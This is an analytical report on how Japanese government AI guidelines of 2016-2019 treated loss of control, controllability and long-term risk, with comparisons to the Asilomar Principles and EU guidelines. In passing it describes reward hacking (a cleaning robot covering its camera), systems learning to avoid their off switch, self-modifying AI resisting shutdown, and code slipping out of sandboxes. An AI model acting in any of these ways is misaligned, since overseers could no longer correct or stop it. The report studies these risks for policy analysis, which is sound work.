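# Loss of control, autonomy and long-term AI risk in Japanese government guidelines of 2016–2019, compared with the Asilomar Principles and the EU ethics guidelines

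## The documents compared and the terms they use

Between 2016 and 2019 the Japanese government published five documents on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Four came from expert groups under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees Japan's telephone, broadcasting and data networks. The fifth came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries. All five are what lawyers call soft law, meaning published principles without legal force.

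Participants at a conference in California agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017, and a group of experts wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI for the European Commission in 2018 and 2019. These texts and the Japanese guidelines all address, to very different degrees, machines that act on their own, AI more capable than people, and the chance that people lose control of either. The Japanese drafters took up loss of control in early 2016, before the other two groups had written anything, but catastrophe remained a marginal topic in their discussion.

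### The documents in date order

The series begins with AIネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), an interim report dated 15 April 2016 whose title means roughly "the wisdom network society that AI networking opens up". AIネットワーク化検討会議 was a study group on AI networking that MIC's policy research institute set up in February 2016 under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. Its members included engineers, lawyers, economists and philosophers. Slides from the institute, 総務省情報通信政策研究所's *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016), list 36 members and date the first meeting to 2 February, so the group wrote its report in a little over ten weeks.

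"AI networking" is the ministry's own term, which the study group defined as building and improving information networks that have AI among their components. The group expected four stages: AI systems first help people while working separately, then link up with each other, then extend people's physical and mental abilities, and finally coexist with people everywhere "like air". The report is more a study than a code of conduct. Its seventy pages cover forecasts, economic estimates, risks and tasks for policymakers, and the group called the contents provisional.

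It also contains eight draft principles for AI research. Two weeks later the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed to her G7 counterparts at Takamatsu that they lead an international discussion of such principles. According to slides from the ministry, 総務省, the eight drafts were circulated with her proposal. The other countries agreed to it, according to AIネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), an overview from that June. On 20 May the government added the search for international principles to its national IT strategy, with transparency and controllability as the two examples.

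The study group's final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (AIネットワーク化検討会議, 2016; "Report 2016"), followed on 20 June. It has the same drafters and advisory status as the interim report and adds a chapter of risk scenarios about robots.

Participants at a conference in January 2017, many of them AI researchers, agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference. The principles are a non-governmental declaration to the AI field. Anyone can sign them, and they are not binding, even on signatories.

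MIC had meanwhile replaced its study group with a larger body, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, described it as an advisory expert group on social, economic, ethical and legal issues. On 28 July 2017 the Conference released nine principles for developers, with explanations. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) gives the title as "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The word "draft" marks the text as a proposal to other governments, and the Conference also published it in English.

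*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) gives the fullest scholarly account of the draft guidelines, drawing on the official documents and interviews with three committee members. Wright lists the nine principles as collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user acceptance and accountability. He quotes the drafters' description of the guidelines as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". One interviewee told him that the computer scientists in the group thought people would be unable to control future AI, while the legal scholars insisted that people must control it. The drafters kept the wording abstract so that both sides could agree.

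The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. A Japanese text came out between the two. The final European version had 52 authors, according to AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2019* (2019), the Japanese conference's report for that year. The Commission chose the experts, but their guidelines are voluntary advice for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI.

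The Japanese government adopted the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* on 29 March 2019, ten days before the final European version appeared. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council made the decision, so this text ranks higher in the government than anything from MIC. A review council had held eight sessions on it in 2018, and Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* studied the minutes statistically. The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI (Draft)* (2019), which Japan later submitted to a United Nations body, announced a round of domestic and international comments before the final version.

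Sudoh again chaired the council, and five of its 25 members, including him, had sat in the MIC study group of 2016. Many of the new members came from business, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and Sony's research laboratory. The council addressed its seven principles to society as a whole, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", and left developers and operators to write more detailed principles for themselves. The OECD's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, classes the text as non-binding and still active.

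The last document is the AI Utilization Guidelines, which contain ten principles. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) is dated 9 August 2019. The OECD's database entry *AI Utilisation Guidelines* says they are meant to encourage voluntary consideration by companies that offer AI services and by business users. Wright says they are also addressed to developers and data providers.

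These texts have stayed in use for a long time by the standards of soft law. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024) explains that MIC and the economy ministry based their joint 2024 AI Guidelines for Business on the Social Principles and also drew on both sets of MIC guidelines and the European text.

### Control, autonomy and machines more capable than people

Controllability is the degree to which people can supervise, correct, disconnect or stop an AI system. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct or stop it. It can be small and local, as when a hacker takes over a delivery robot and the operator's stop button no longer works. In the most extreme case, AI as a whole escapes human direction.

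In a single table row on loss of control, the ministry's 2016 slides, by 総務省情報通信政策研究所, list both an AI network system that runs wild and the arrival of superintelligence or of the "singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating pace. A sentence about losing control in a Japanese document may therefore concern either a faulty machine or the future of humanity, and readers can tell which only from the context.

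Machine autonomy is a system's capacity to judge and act without step-by-step human direction. A self-driving car shows this autonomy when it brakes for a child without human input. This does not mean the car is out of control, since the passenger may still be able to switch it off.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle unfamiliar problems across most fields about as well as people can. A program that could learn bookkeeping one week and plan a hospital's night shifts the next would come close, but a chess program does not qualify, however strong it is. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks, such as a system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and negotiators at their own work.

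The drafters of 2016 knew both ideas. In a footnote, AIネットワーク化検討会議 reported what an earlier ministry panel had concluded in 2015. Most of that panel doubted that AI would match people by 2045 in abilities that depend on having a body and a social life, but the panel thought AI that surpasses people was achievable over a longer period. The Japanese term for AGI also appears in the interim report's section on competition policy, where one of the listed opinions treats AGI as something to promote and urges Japan to press other countries for *open* AGI development.

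Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Superintelligence would be an existential risk only under further assumptions, chiefly that people could not control it and that it would act against their interests.

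The Social Principles open with challenges that "endanger the survival of humankind", but the examples are environmental damage, economic disparity and the depletion of resources rather than AI. The Cabinet Office presents AI as the technology that could save society from these challenges.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to decide for themselves. A patient exercises it when she chooses between two treatments. If software hides one of them from her, she loses some of that autonomy.

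The Japanese word 自律 (*jiritsu*), like the English word "autonomy", applies to both people and machines. In the interim report, AIネットワーク化検討会議 named "human dignity and the autonomy of the individual" as one of the basic values of the future society. Thirty pages later, the same word describes AI systems whose highly autonomous judgment and action might end in loss of control. In the slides, the two senses appear within a few lines of each other. The entry on accidents describes a car or robot that acts on its own judgment and causes harm, and the entry on dignity and individual autonomy describes an AI network that manipulates people's decisions without their noticing.

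In these documents, "autonomy" mostly refers to the autonomy of people, not machines. Wright's summary of the 2017 draft places respect for individual autonomy under the ethics principle and lists controllability as a separate principle. The 2019 Utilization Guidelines have a principle called "human dignity and individual autonomy", which also concerns people, as does the European experts' "respect for human autonomy".

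A search for the word "autonomy" can also miss passages about personal autonomy. In the Social Principles, the Cabinet Office applies the word to machines when it paraphrases the European experts' definition of AI as a system that "may have some autonomy". It covers personal autonomy without using the word, in the rule that people "must judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI.

Machine autonomy can reduce or increase personal autonomy. When a bank lets software decide every loan application, its staff lose that decision, but a self-driving car gives some independence back to an old man who can no longer drive. So a principle in favour of personal autonomy does not show how much autonomy its drafters would have given machines.

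### Comparing unlike texts

A ministry's soft law, a conference declaration and an expert group's advice serve different purposes, so leaving out a topic means something different in each. The participants at Asilomar could include a concern without consulting any ministry, while Japanese officials wanted texts that other governments would accept. One member of the Cabinet Office's council told Wright that it had discussed a principle against military AI, in the spirit of the war-renouncing article of Japan's constitution, but had dropped it so that international consensus would remain possible. The published principles don't mention this discussion. The absence of existential risk from the same document is therefore weak evidence of what its drafters believed, and better evidence of what they thought a government could publish.

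The Japanese drafters also drew on work from abroad. The interim report of 2016 cites a 2015 research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, which later hosted the Asilomar conference, in support of its controllability principle. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on ways of limiting what an AI can do. A member of the Conference toward AI Network Society told Wright that the MIC principles combined existing ones from abroad, including the institute's. Minutes of the Cabinet Office's council show members checking their wording against the European guidelines, of which only a draft existed before April 2019.

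Copying may fully explain why the texts agree in places, so their differences are more informative, especially where the Japanese drafters had seen a foreign wording and chose not to use it.

### Whether a risk is named, assessed and acted on

The interim report's scheme for handling risk is a better basis for comparing these documents than counting how often they mention a danger, because a mention alone commits nobody to anything. The scheme comes from food safety and from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. An organisation first assesses a risk by estimating when harm might occur, how likely it is and how large it would be. It then manages the risk by choosing a response and carrying it out. Throughout, it discusses the risk with the people affected.

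This report checks whether each text names a risk, assesses it, and recommends action on it. For example, "AI might slip out of human control" would only name a risk. "This could happen once most systems run on shared networks, and nobody can yet estimate the odds" would assess it, though not in much depth. "Developers should test the emergency stop before release" would recommend action.

The second question needs a fair standard, because no one can give a trustworthy probability for superintelligence. The study group AIネットワーク化検討会議 divided risks into two classes. It treated accidents with self-driving cars and drones as predictable enough to estimate, and humanity's loss of control over AI networks as "uncertain". For uncertain risks, it recommended working through several scenarios and revising the judgment as knowledge grows. By that standard, a worked scenario counts as an assessment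 even without a probability.

For the third question, a statement counts as a request only if it specifies who should act and what they should do. The Social Principles include the sentence "Society must make firm efforts to conduct risk management", which is strongly worded but does not specify who in particular must act. The standard cannot require legal force, because none of these texts would meet it.

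The documents' different lengths still affect the comparison. The Asilomar Principles are a declaration of 23 short principles with no room for scenarios, so the lack of any assessment there means little, though it would be significant in a seventy-page study with a chapter on risk.

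## Loss of control in the Japanese ministry's risk scenarios of 2016

The communications ministry's study group dealt with loss of control in both of its 2016 reports. In April it expected this risk to appear only in the last stage of AI's development. In June, after working through 20 scenarios about robots, it concluded that smaller losses of control could come much sooner.

### Four stages of AI networking

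The Conference on Networking among AIs (AIネットワーク化検討会議) adapted its four stages from the ministry's 2015 panel and defined them by how closely AI systems connect with one another and with people. In the first stage, each system works separately, though it may use the internet. The group thought this stage had already begun, because programs were searching case law for law firms and screening insurance applications.

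At stage two, AI systems form networks. A self-driving car might receive data on the road surface from sensors on utility poles and pass it to the cars behind, and some AI systems would coordinate others with different specialities. Stage three connects AI to the human body and brain, for example through devices that decode brain activity. At stage four, AI networks surround people, and almost everyone depends on them daily. The group compared these networks to the air, a capable butler, and a friend or relative who shares one's troubles.

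The group then estimated when each type of risk would first appear. It put cyberattacks, car accidents, crime, privacy violations and opaque algorithms at stage one, and trouble from many different AI systems sharing a network at stage two. At stage three, it feared that AI networks could manipulate people's consciousness. Loss of control came last, at stage four, along with the manipulation of democratic politics by AI. The group worried that AI networks capable of "highly autonomous judgment and action" would escape human control. It called all these timings provisional and advised people to prepare for surprises.

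The interim report does not explain why it puts loss of control at stage four. The most likely reason is that society would by then depend on AI networks everywhere, so a runaway system would affect everyone and people could hardly switch it off. But the stages measure how connected AI is, and a system can be autonomous without being connected. An extremely capable system on a single isolated computer would still belong to stage one. The group also expected that AI that can, so to speak, "think for itself", by which it meant learning from data what to look for without people telling it, would spread during stage one.

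In its April slides, AIネットワーク化検討会議 had already allowed for an earlier loss of control, at stage one, but listed it under opacity. The slides describe this risk as algorithms becoming so obscure that people find it hard or impossible to control the system properly.

Stage four was also the group's goal, because its "wisdom network society" belongs there. In Report 2016, AIネットワーク化検討会議 explained why it worded the two differently. It described stage four as "people and AI networks" coexisting, which is a state of affairs. For its ideal society it wrote that "people coexist with AI networks", because it wanted people to stay at the centre and put the technology to use. The best and worst outcomes therefore both belong to stage four, and they differ in whether people remain in charge. The 2015 panel had made a similar point by comparing AI with fire, which people learned to use.

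### The answer to fears of domination

Both reports open with the fear that AI will come to rule over people. AI was overtaking people at games such as shogi and go, which had seemed to require a specifically human intelligence. AIネットワーク化検討会議 noted that some pessimists expected AI to defeat humanity intellectually, take its jobs and dominate it. The group replied that people still design AI and make the rules of the game, and that they can build AI networks, master them and use them to shape a new society. It concluded that it was time to prepare guidelines, while AI was only beginning to develop rapidly.

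This is a good argument for writing guidelines early but a poor answer to the pessimists, because it is about 2016 and they were talking about the future. Designing a system also does not guarantee control over it. The programmers of a strong go program wrote its learning rules, but they cannot predict its moves and would lose to it.

The group's reply to the pessimists fails altogether if AI takes over the design work. The group knew this was possible, since it discussed predictions of the singularity on the next page. It also relied on a forecast by the 2015 panel, which thought that artificial intellects whose ability to judge and create might match people's were certain to arrive in the near future, with or without a singularity. The group used these forecasts to argue that policymakers should prepare, but it never discussed how they affected its reply, which it reprinted almost word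 for word two months later.

### How the group built its scenarios

In June AIネットワーク化検討会議 applied its April advice about scenarios to robots. It chose them because they are physical objects, so it is fairly easy to imagine where people would use them and what could go wrong. It defined robots loosely, since a control system without a body may soon move separate objects over a network. Four members, including a lawyer and a consultant to the ministry's research institute, gave particular help with the drafting. The group presented the results as a trial and a model for later scenarios.

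The group began with ten types of risk in two categories. Four types concern AI that does not function as it should: security failures, network failures, opacity and loss of control. The other six concern harm to people's rights and to institutions: accidents, crime, damage to consumers, violations of privacy, threats to human dignity and personal autonomy, and threats to democracy and government. The group wrote two scenarios for each type, 20 in all.

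For each scenario, it described what happens and estimated the stage at which this could first occur, the probability (from low to high) and the damage (from small to large). It entered "uncertain" where it could not judge the probability or the damage. It also noted which further risks the event could set off, and listed a response under the three headings of its April scheme: assessment, management and discussion.

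One of the 20 scenarios concerns a robot dog. Its owner does not know enough to keep the software up to date, a remote-control virus infects the dog, and criminals use the dog to commit a burglary or steal information. In its slides, AIネットワーク化検討会議 put this at stage one, with high probability and medium damage. The further risks are breaches of security and privacy, and crime. The group suggested updating the software automatically, stopping an infected dog and disconnecting it from the network.

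Half of the scenarios belong to stage one, seven to stage two, two to stage three and one to stage four, so the group focused mostly on the near future. Loss of control is the main risk in two scenarios. In six others it results from another problem, such as a network delay, a badly designed interface or a driver who takes his hands off the wheel.

### Four ways of losing control

The slides contain these ratings for four of the scenarios:

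| Scenario | Stage | Probability | Damage | Further risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked firmware | 1 | Low | Large | Nothing can replace the robot until its repair; other robots stop or go out of control |
| Driver unable to take over a Level 3 car | 1 (2020s) | Medium | Medium | Accident; loss of transport |
| Unforeseen links between systems | 2 | Low | Large | Security failure; accident; loss of control |
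| "Stray robots" demanding political rights | 4 | Low | Large | Loss of control |

In the first scenario, an attacker takes over a robot's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, or installs a false update, and the robot starts doing things that nobody intended. AIネットワーク化検討会議 recommended disconnecting the robot from the network, stopping or restarting it, and then restoring it. This works only if the off switch does not depend on the software that the attacker controls, a problem the group did not discuss.

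Automatic updates, the remedy for the robot dog, protect it from viruses, but an attacker can also take over a robot through a false update. In April, AIネットワーク化検討会議 had warned that preventing one risk can create another, a point it took from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The tables treat each scenario separately, so they do not compare the risk a remedy prevents with the risk it creates.

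In the second scenario, a Level 3 self-driving car malfunctions without being attacked, and the driver cannot take over, either because his skills have faded or because the machinery does not let him. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but relies on the driver to take over in an emergency. AIネットワーク化検討会議 expected this scenario in the 2020s and proposed tests and courses to maintain drivers' skills, along with monitoring and better information for drivers. The courses would address faded skills but not faulty machinery.

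This scenario applies well beyond cars. Whenever AI does the routine work and people step in only for emergencies, they lose practice in the skills an emergency requires. People can then lose control of a system even if it has become no more intelligent or autonomous since it went on sale.

The third scenario starts from an advantage of AI networking, that developers can combine modules flexibly. Some modules connect in an unplanned way, the combined system processes data unexpectedly, and a robot does something unforeseen, even though each part may be working as its maker intended. The group proposed finding the cause and, where necessary, repeating the integration tests, which check whether separately built parts work together.

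Testers can only try the combinations they think of, and nobody thought of the one in this scenario. Repeating the tests would therefore mostly help to prevent a repeat of the same accident. Report 2016 includes a better idea among the members' opinions, a call for international tests across manufacturers as AI comes into general use. AIネットワーク化検討会議 was less optimistic about a related case, in which several AI systems jointly operate a robot and nobody can trace why it acted as it did. The group gave that case a medium probability, again with large damage.

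### The stray robots

The group placed its only stage-four scenario under democracy and government. In it, discarded robots band together and demand rights from humans, including the right to take part in politics. The Japanese term for these robots, 野良ロボット (*nora robotto*), is modelled on the ordinary words for stray dogs and cats.

AIネットワーク化検討会議 thought that assessing this risk would first require asking whether robots could become intelligent enough to want rights and, if so, whether they would really demand them. To manage the risk, the group suggested considering a registration system to keep robots from becoming strays, and placing prior limits on the development of AI that might rebel against people. It also wanted a public discussion about the relationship between robots and humans.

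Registration is aimed at owners, who would find it harder to dump a robot registered in their name, as cars are. Limits on development are far more drastic, and none of the other 19 scenarios includes a proposal to keep developers from building a kind of AI. The closest is the scenario of a robot that recreates a dead person, where the group wanted a debate on whether to ban such robots in principle. The 2015 panel had told policymakers to assume that technical progress would not stop, so even a short proposal to hold some of it back is notable.

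But the proposal takes up only part of one table cell. The group did not state who would impose the limits, or how anyone could recognise AI that might rebel before building it. The proposal therefore falls short of a recommendation, if a recommendation must name who should act and what they should do. AIネットワーク化検討会議 did not include it in the 20 policy tasks at the end of Report 2016. The closest task there is about limiting an AI system's abilities as part of the controllability principle.

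English-speaking readers got a garbled version of the scenario. Whalen, in *Rogue Robots*, retold a story from the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* in which robots cast aside their human masters and developers need to give AI a "programmed fear" of rising up. In the ministry's table, people cast aside the robots, and the proposal is to limit development. The mistake about fear probably comes from the Japanese word おそれ (*osore*), which can mean "fear" or "risk"; the group was writing about AI that poses a risk of rebelling.

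Even in the correct version, the scenario is milder than the domination that the pessimists feared, because robots that ask for the vote still recognise people's authority to grant it. The group listed loss of control only as a possible consequence of the demand. The robots need only be intelligent enough to want rights, not more intelligent than people, so the scenario is not about superintelligence.

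### Early failures and spreading failures

AIネットワーク化検討会議 recalled that it had expected loss of control at stage four because it was thinking of highly autonomous networks running wild. The firmware and Level 3 scenarios showed that control could also fail much earlier and at a "local and small-scale" level. The group therefore wanted prompt measures against local loss of control wherever people use AI networks.

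This finding depends partly on a change in what "loss of control" meant, from only a runaway AI network in April to one that also included a single robot or car in June. The wider meaning makes an early date almost certain, because people have always lost control of machines. The finding was still useful because it gave manufacturers and officials something to do right away. However, it did not settle anything about the runaway network, since the group neither moved that risk to an earlier stage nor developed it into a scenario. The group also classed hijacked firmware as small-scale after rating its damage as large, which is odd.

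The group also found that when one AI system or robot suffers a security failure, a loss of control or an accident, the same kinds of failure can spread to others on its network. It concluded that measures for individual machines would not be enough and that someone had to deal with chains of failures across the whole network.

In one of the accident scenarios, self-driving cars share false information, or reinforce one another's reactions, until the traffic system breaks down and accidents follow. AIネットワーク化検討会議 placed this scenario at stage two, rated its probability low and its damage large, and recommended preparing for manual operation in case the system fails.

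This is the more important finding because connected systems can fail together. Suppose a company runs ten thousand delivery robots. If they break down independently, only a few fail on any given day. But if they all accept updates from the same server, one false update can take over the whole fleet in an afternoon. Rating each scenario separately cannot capture this risk, and some members asked for a study of all the risks together.

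Together, the findings also suggest a risk that the group did not spell out. If control can fail locally at stage one, and failures can spread once systems are linked at stage two, then people could lose control on a large scale well before stage four. This would not require superintelligence or any wish by AI systems to rebel. It is probably the most plausible route to catastrophe in the exercise, but none of the 20 scenarios follows it to the end.

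### Unknown probabilities and missing extremes

The ratings are imprecise. "Low" has no time span or reference group. If each robot has a one-in-10,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year, the probability is low for a single owner, but a country with a million robots would have about a hundred hijackings a year. "Large" has no unit, such as deaths or yen, and is the top of the scale, so a hijacked robot, a paralysed traffic system and the end of humanity would all get the same rating.

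The tables also have no entry for whether people could repair the damage. Two months earlier, in April, AIネットワーク化検討会議 had discussed the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive action against serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. The group neither adopted nor rejected the principle, and recommended further study of its merits and the criticisms of it. The response to hijacked firmware ends with restoring the robot, which is reasonable in that case, but without an entry for permanent harm, a risk could not be marked as existential.

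AIネットワーク化検討会議 used the word "uncertain" in four of the 20 scenarios. For instance, it could not judge how likely it was that a criminal would take over the AI connected to someone else's brain, or how much harm would result if terrorists entered Japan through remote-controlled robots without passing through immigration.

None of the eight scenarios that involve loss of control has such an entry. The group rated the probability of the stray-robot scenario "low", although it had left open whether robots could ever want rights and whether they would demand them. The probability depends on both answers, so it is unknown. In April the group had used humanity's loss of control over AI networks as its example of an uncertain risk, so the confident rating in June is hard to explain. Perhaps "low" meant only that the group found the idea far-fetched.

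Report 2016 contains no scenario in which humanity dies out, and none in which AI as a whole escapes human direction. Superintelligence, which the April slides had listed under loss of control, is also missing from the tables. AIネットワーク化検討会議 did consider other speculative possibilities, including the stray robots, the robot copies of the dead, and what would happen to ideas of life and death if people could upload the contents of their brains to computers.

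The choice of robots explains part of the gap. It is easy to picture a robot being hijacked, crashing or wandering the streets. An AI system without a body that copies itself from server to server is much harder to picture, and the group did not arrive at such a case despite its loose definition of a robot. In the interim report, AIネットワーク化検討会議 had warned that lay people overestimate risks that come to mind easily. The group exposed its own experts to a similar bias by choosing robots because they are easy to imagine.

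The group also considered few causes of lost control: attackers, careless owners, unpractised drivers, faults and unplanned connections. No scenario has an AI pursuing a goal that its developers gave it in a way they did not want, or changing itself so that they can no longer stop it. The group listed the risks of self-modifying AI and the control of AI's goals under its controllability principle, but did not turn either into a scenario.

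AIネットワーク化検討会議 asked for more scenarios to be added to its list as the technology developed. Among the opinions in Report 2016, it also recorded a warning that listing some risks may delay the response to unknown, unlisted ones. The existing format had room for an extreme scenario in which AI that modifies itself spreads through the network and resists being stopped, rated at stage four with uncertain probability and large damage. The group accepted "uncertain" as a probability rating, so the lack of a reliable estimate cannot explain why it left this scenario out.

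## The controllability principle, from eight principles in 2016 to the draft guidelines of 2017

The controllability principle set out what developers should do, which the risk scenarios of 2016 had not done. The Japanese drafters revised it several times between April 2016 and July 2017. They weakened it from a duty to ensure human control of AI to a request that developers pay attention to it, but they also worked out in more detail what control would involve.

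### Eight principles for the G7

The ministers at Takamatsu received 総務省's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a one-page handout in English. It lists eight principles, each about a line long: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The third is "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The ministry did not explain what a developer would have to do, and the handout has nothing about tests, monitoring or off switches. The ministry suggested the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models.

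The phrase sets three demanding requirements. "Ensuring" requires a result, not just an effort. The "AI network system" covers the whole network, including every AI system linked to it. "By humans" rules out leaving control to another AI. Later versions dropped all three requirements.

The ministry also worded controllability more strictly than safety, where it asked only for "giving consideration" to the lives and bodies of users and third parties. This order of priorities is strange, since harm to people is the main reason to want control.

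In its final report that June, AIネットワーク化検討会議 divided the principle into nine tasks. The first three were to assess the risk that a network does something unintended because many kinds of AI share it, because a user or outsider has altered an AI, or because an AI has altered itself. The design tasks were to limit an AI's abilities (for example, with restricted network access and an emergency stop), to control its motives through rules, goals and reward functions, and to keep the whole system's behaviour consistent. Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction between abilities and motives in *Superintelligence*. The remaining tasks dealt with management, such as deciding who holds the right of control. The group worded the design and management tasks as matters for study, so these tasks did not yet commit developers to anything.

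### The issue papers of December 2016

The Conference toward AI Network Society took over the drafting in October. According to the minutes, thirty members or their stand-ins, some from NEC, NTT Data and Hitachi, attended the first meeting of its subcommittee on development principles on 8 November.

The members suggested ways to control AI and pointed out risks. Hori, the subcommittee's technical adviser, wanted developers to take every available measure to prevent AI from becoming uncontrollable. He said they should be able to change an AI's evaluation function, which determines what it treats as a good result, and to undo its actions. Kurihara proposed testing AI in a fenced-off or simulated "AI ranch". He also warned that a swarm of programs can behave very differently from any one of them. Takahashi raised reward hacking, in which a system tampers with its own reward function and does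 things its designers never intended. Itakura pointed out that an emergency stop can itself cause an accident, for example if a car cuts its engine in the fast lane, so developers also need a procedure for handing control to a person.

The Conference's secretariat, the ministry's research institute, turned these ideas into an issue paper dated 13 December. It proposed that developers verify and validate controllability in advance. Verification checks that a system is formally consistent, and validation checks that it does in substance what people want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could pass verification but fail validation by covering its camera. The secretariat listed this kind of reward hacking among the risks and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and other AI researchers.

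AI would need a stricter test if the probability of losing control of it was high or uncertain. Developers would have to experiment with it in a closed laboratory, with no connection to outside networks, before anyone used it in society. The study group had classed humanity's loss of control over AI networks as an uncertain risk, so under this proposal nobody would have to show that the danger was likely before asking for the test.

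For systems already in use, the secretariat proposed that people "or other trustworthy AI" be able to supervise them effectively and to stop, disconnect or repair them. It also asked for guidance on technical standards for emergency stops. One of its references was a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on learning methods that remove a system's incentive to avoid its off switch. A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid the switch because it receives no rewards while it is off. The secretariat left completely open the question of how to supervise AI that improves itself or develops other AI.

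The secretariat first omitted the words "by humans" from the controllability principle in this paper. It quoted the principle from Report 2016 twice, once with the words and once without, and gave no reason. The later summaries also omit them. This may be simple abbreviation, but it is consistent with the proposal for AI supervisors, which Hori and Kurihara had both favoured and which the April wording would have ruled out.

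On 28 December the secretariat published a revised summary for public comment. It suggested that developers "should ensure" these measures, whereas two weeks earlier the secretariat had asked whether they "would be required". The summary limited the demand for explainable AI to what was reasonable given technical and economic circumstances, but it attached no such condition to controllability. The principle was never stronger than in this version, although the whole text was still a proposal phrased as a question.

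### Limits on the principle's reach

The December papers also limited where the principle would apply. The secretariat proposed to exempt research in closed spaces such as sealed laboratories, out of respect for academic freedom and because the risk to the outside world was relatively low. Developers would only have to prepare their AI to follow the principles by the time they connected it to an outside network or put it to use. The laboratory test for dangerous AI would therefore fall outside the guidelines, and its results would matter only when developers were about to release the AI from the laboratory.

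The secretariat considered legal regulation premature, at least until the likelihood of harm became conspicuous. It suggested other incentives, such as conditions on public procurement and research grants. An independent body could also certify AI whose developers voluntarily supplied information about it, and the law could reduce the liability of people who relied on the certificate.

The order of the principles was also debated. The secretariat wanted to add a principle of collaboration, about making AI systems work together, and compared two places for it. Putting transparency and controllability first would open the list with problems peculiar to AI. But anyone who quoted the first two or three principles as examples would then mention only the reduction of risk, which the secretariat saw as a disadvantage. In the final list, collaboration came first and controllability third. The order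 did not change what developers had to do, but it shows that officials were thinking about how prominent risk would look.

### Objections in January 2017

The ministry accepted comments until 31 January 2017. One commenter objected that the principle was hard to achieve because it was unclear whether anyone could stop AI safely, and said the drafters should look for ways to make the remaining risk acceptable to society.

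The Conference replied that the principles were not standards developers had to meet. It said developers should pay attention to controllability as far as their technology allowed, and then explain what they had done, including the limits of their control.

This largely concedes the objection, since it replaces a duty to control AI with a duty to be open about how far one can control it. That is reasonable for many products. If a hospital knows that a care robot needs four seconds to stop, it can keep the robot away from the stairs. But openness helps much less when the people affected didn't buy the product or see the explanation.

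Other commenters thought the drafters were asking too much of software makers, who cannot guarantee the control or safety of a whole machine. The Conference agreed and applied its requests to complete AI systems instead of AI software. This makes sense for an off switch, which is part of the robot rather than the image-recognition program inside it, but less sense for reward hacking, because the reward function is part of the software and the software's makers may be the only people who understand that function.

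The certification scheme met resistance too. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, wrote that third-party certification and disclosure by developers might discourage developers and impede innovation. The Conference deleted the certification proposal to avoid suggesting that the government planned to make certification compulsory. But it had just made candour the developer's main duty, and certification was the most direct way for outsiders to check that developers were meeting it.

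The Conference also widened the exemption for closed research. One commenter wanted it to cover cloud networks closed only by software, and the Conference added "sandboxes" with sufficient security to its examples. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a program. In December the secretariat had defined a closed space as one with measures that block influence in both directions. Software can do that, but a system that is good at finding flaws in code might get through.

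The Conference refused one request, from a commenter who wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that does not act autonomously because that was the kind already in wide use. It replied that the technology was advancing faster than expected and that Western governments and private groups were also taking autonomous AI into account.

### Nine principles in July 2017

The Conference (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) published a summary of its draft in *報告書2017* (2017). In translation, the controllability principle reads "Developers pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". Developers should "strive" to verify and validate controllability in advance. It is "desirable" that they pay attention to whether people or trustworthy AI can supervise the system and respond effectively, as far as is reasonable and possible given the technology they use. These quotations are from the ministry's summary, and the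 full draft contains longer explanations.

| Date | Testing before use | Supervising and stopping | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, but control "by humans" | "Ensuring" |
| 13 December 2016 | Verification and validation; closed laboratory if the risk is high or uncertain | People or trustworthy AI stop, disconnect or repair the system | "Would be required", as a question |
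| 28 December 2016 | The same | The same | "Should ensure", as a suggestion |
| July 2017 | Verification and validation | People or trustworthy AI supervise and respond, within reason | "Strive", "desirable" |

The July summary omits the closed laboratory, but this is weak evidence that the drafters abandoned it, because the summary reduces each principle to a few lines. The change of verb is better evidence because the verb is in the principle itself.

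The drafters lowered the demands on developers across the list, not only for controllability. Transparency and security had also begun with "ensuring" in 2016, and the draft changed this to "pay attention". For accountability, "accomplishing" in the April handout became "strive". One of the draft's stated aims was to avoid burdening developers excessively. The softer wording therefore doesn't show that the drafters had stopped worrying about loss of control in particular. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright also quotes the draft's introduction as saying that it was "NOT appropriate" for governments to treat the principles as a step towards regulation (capitals in the original).

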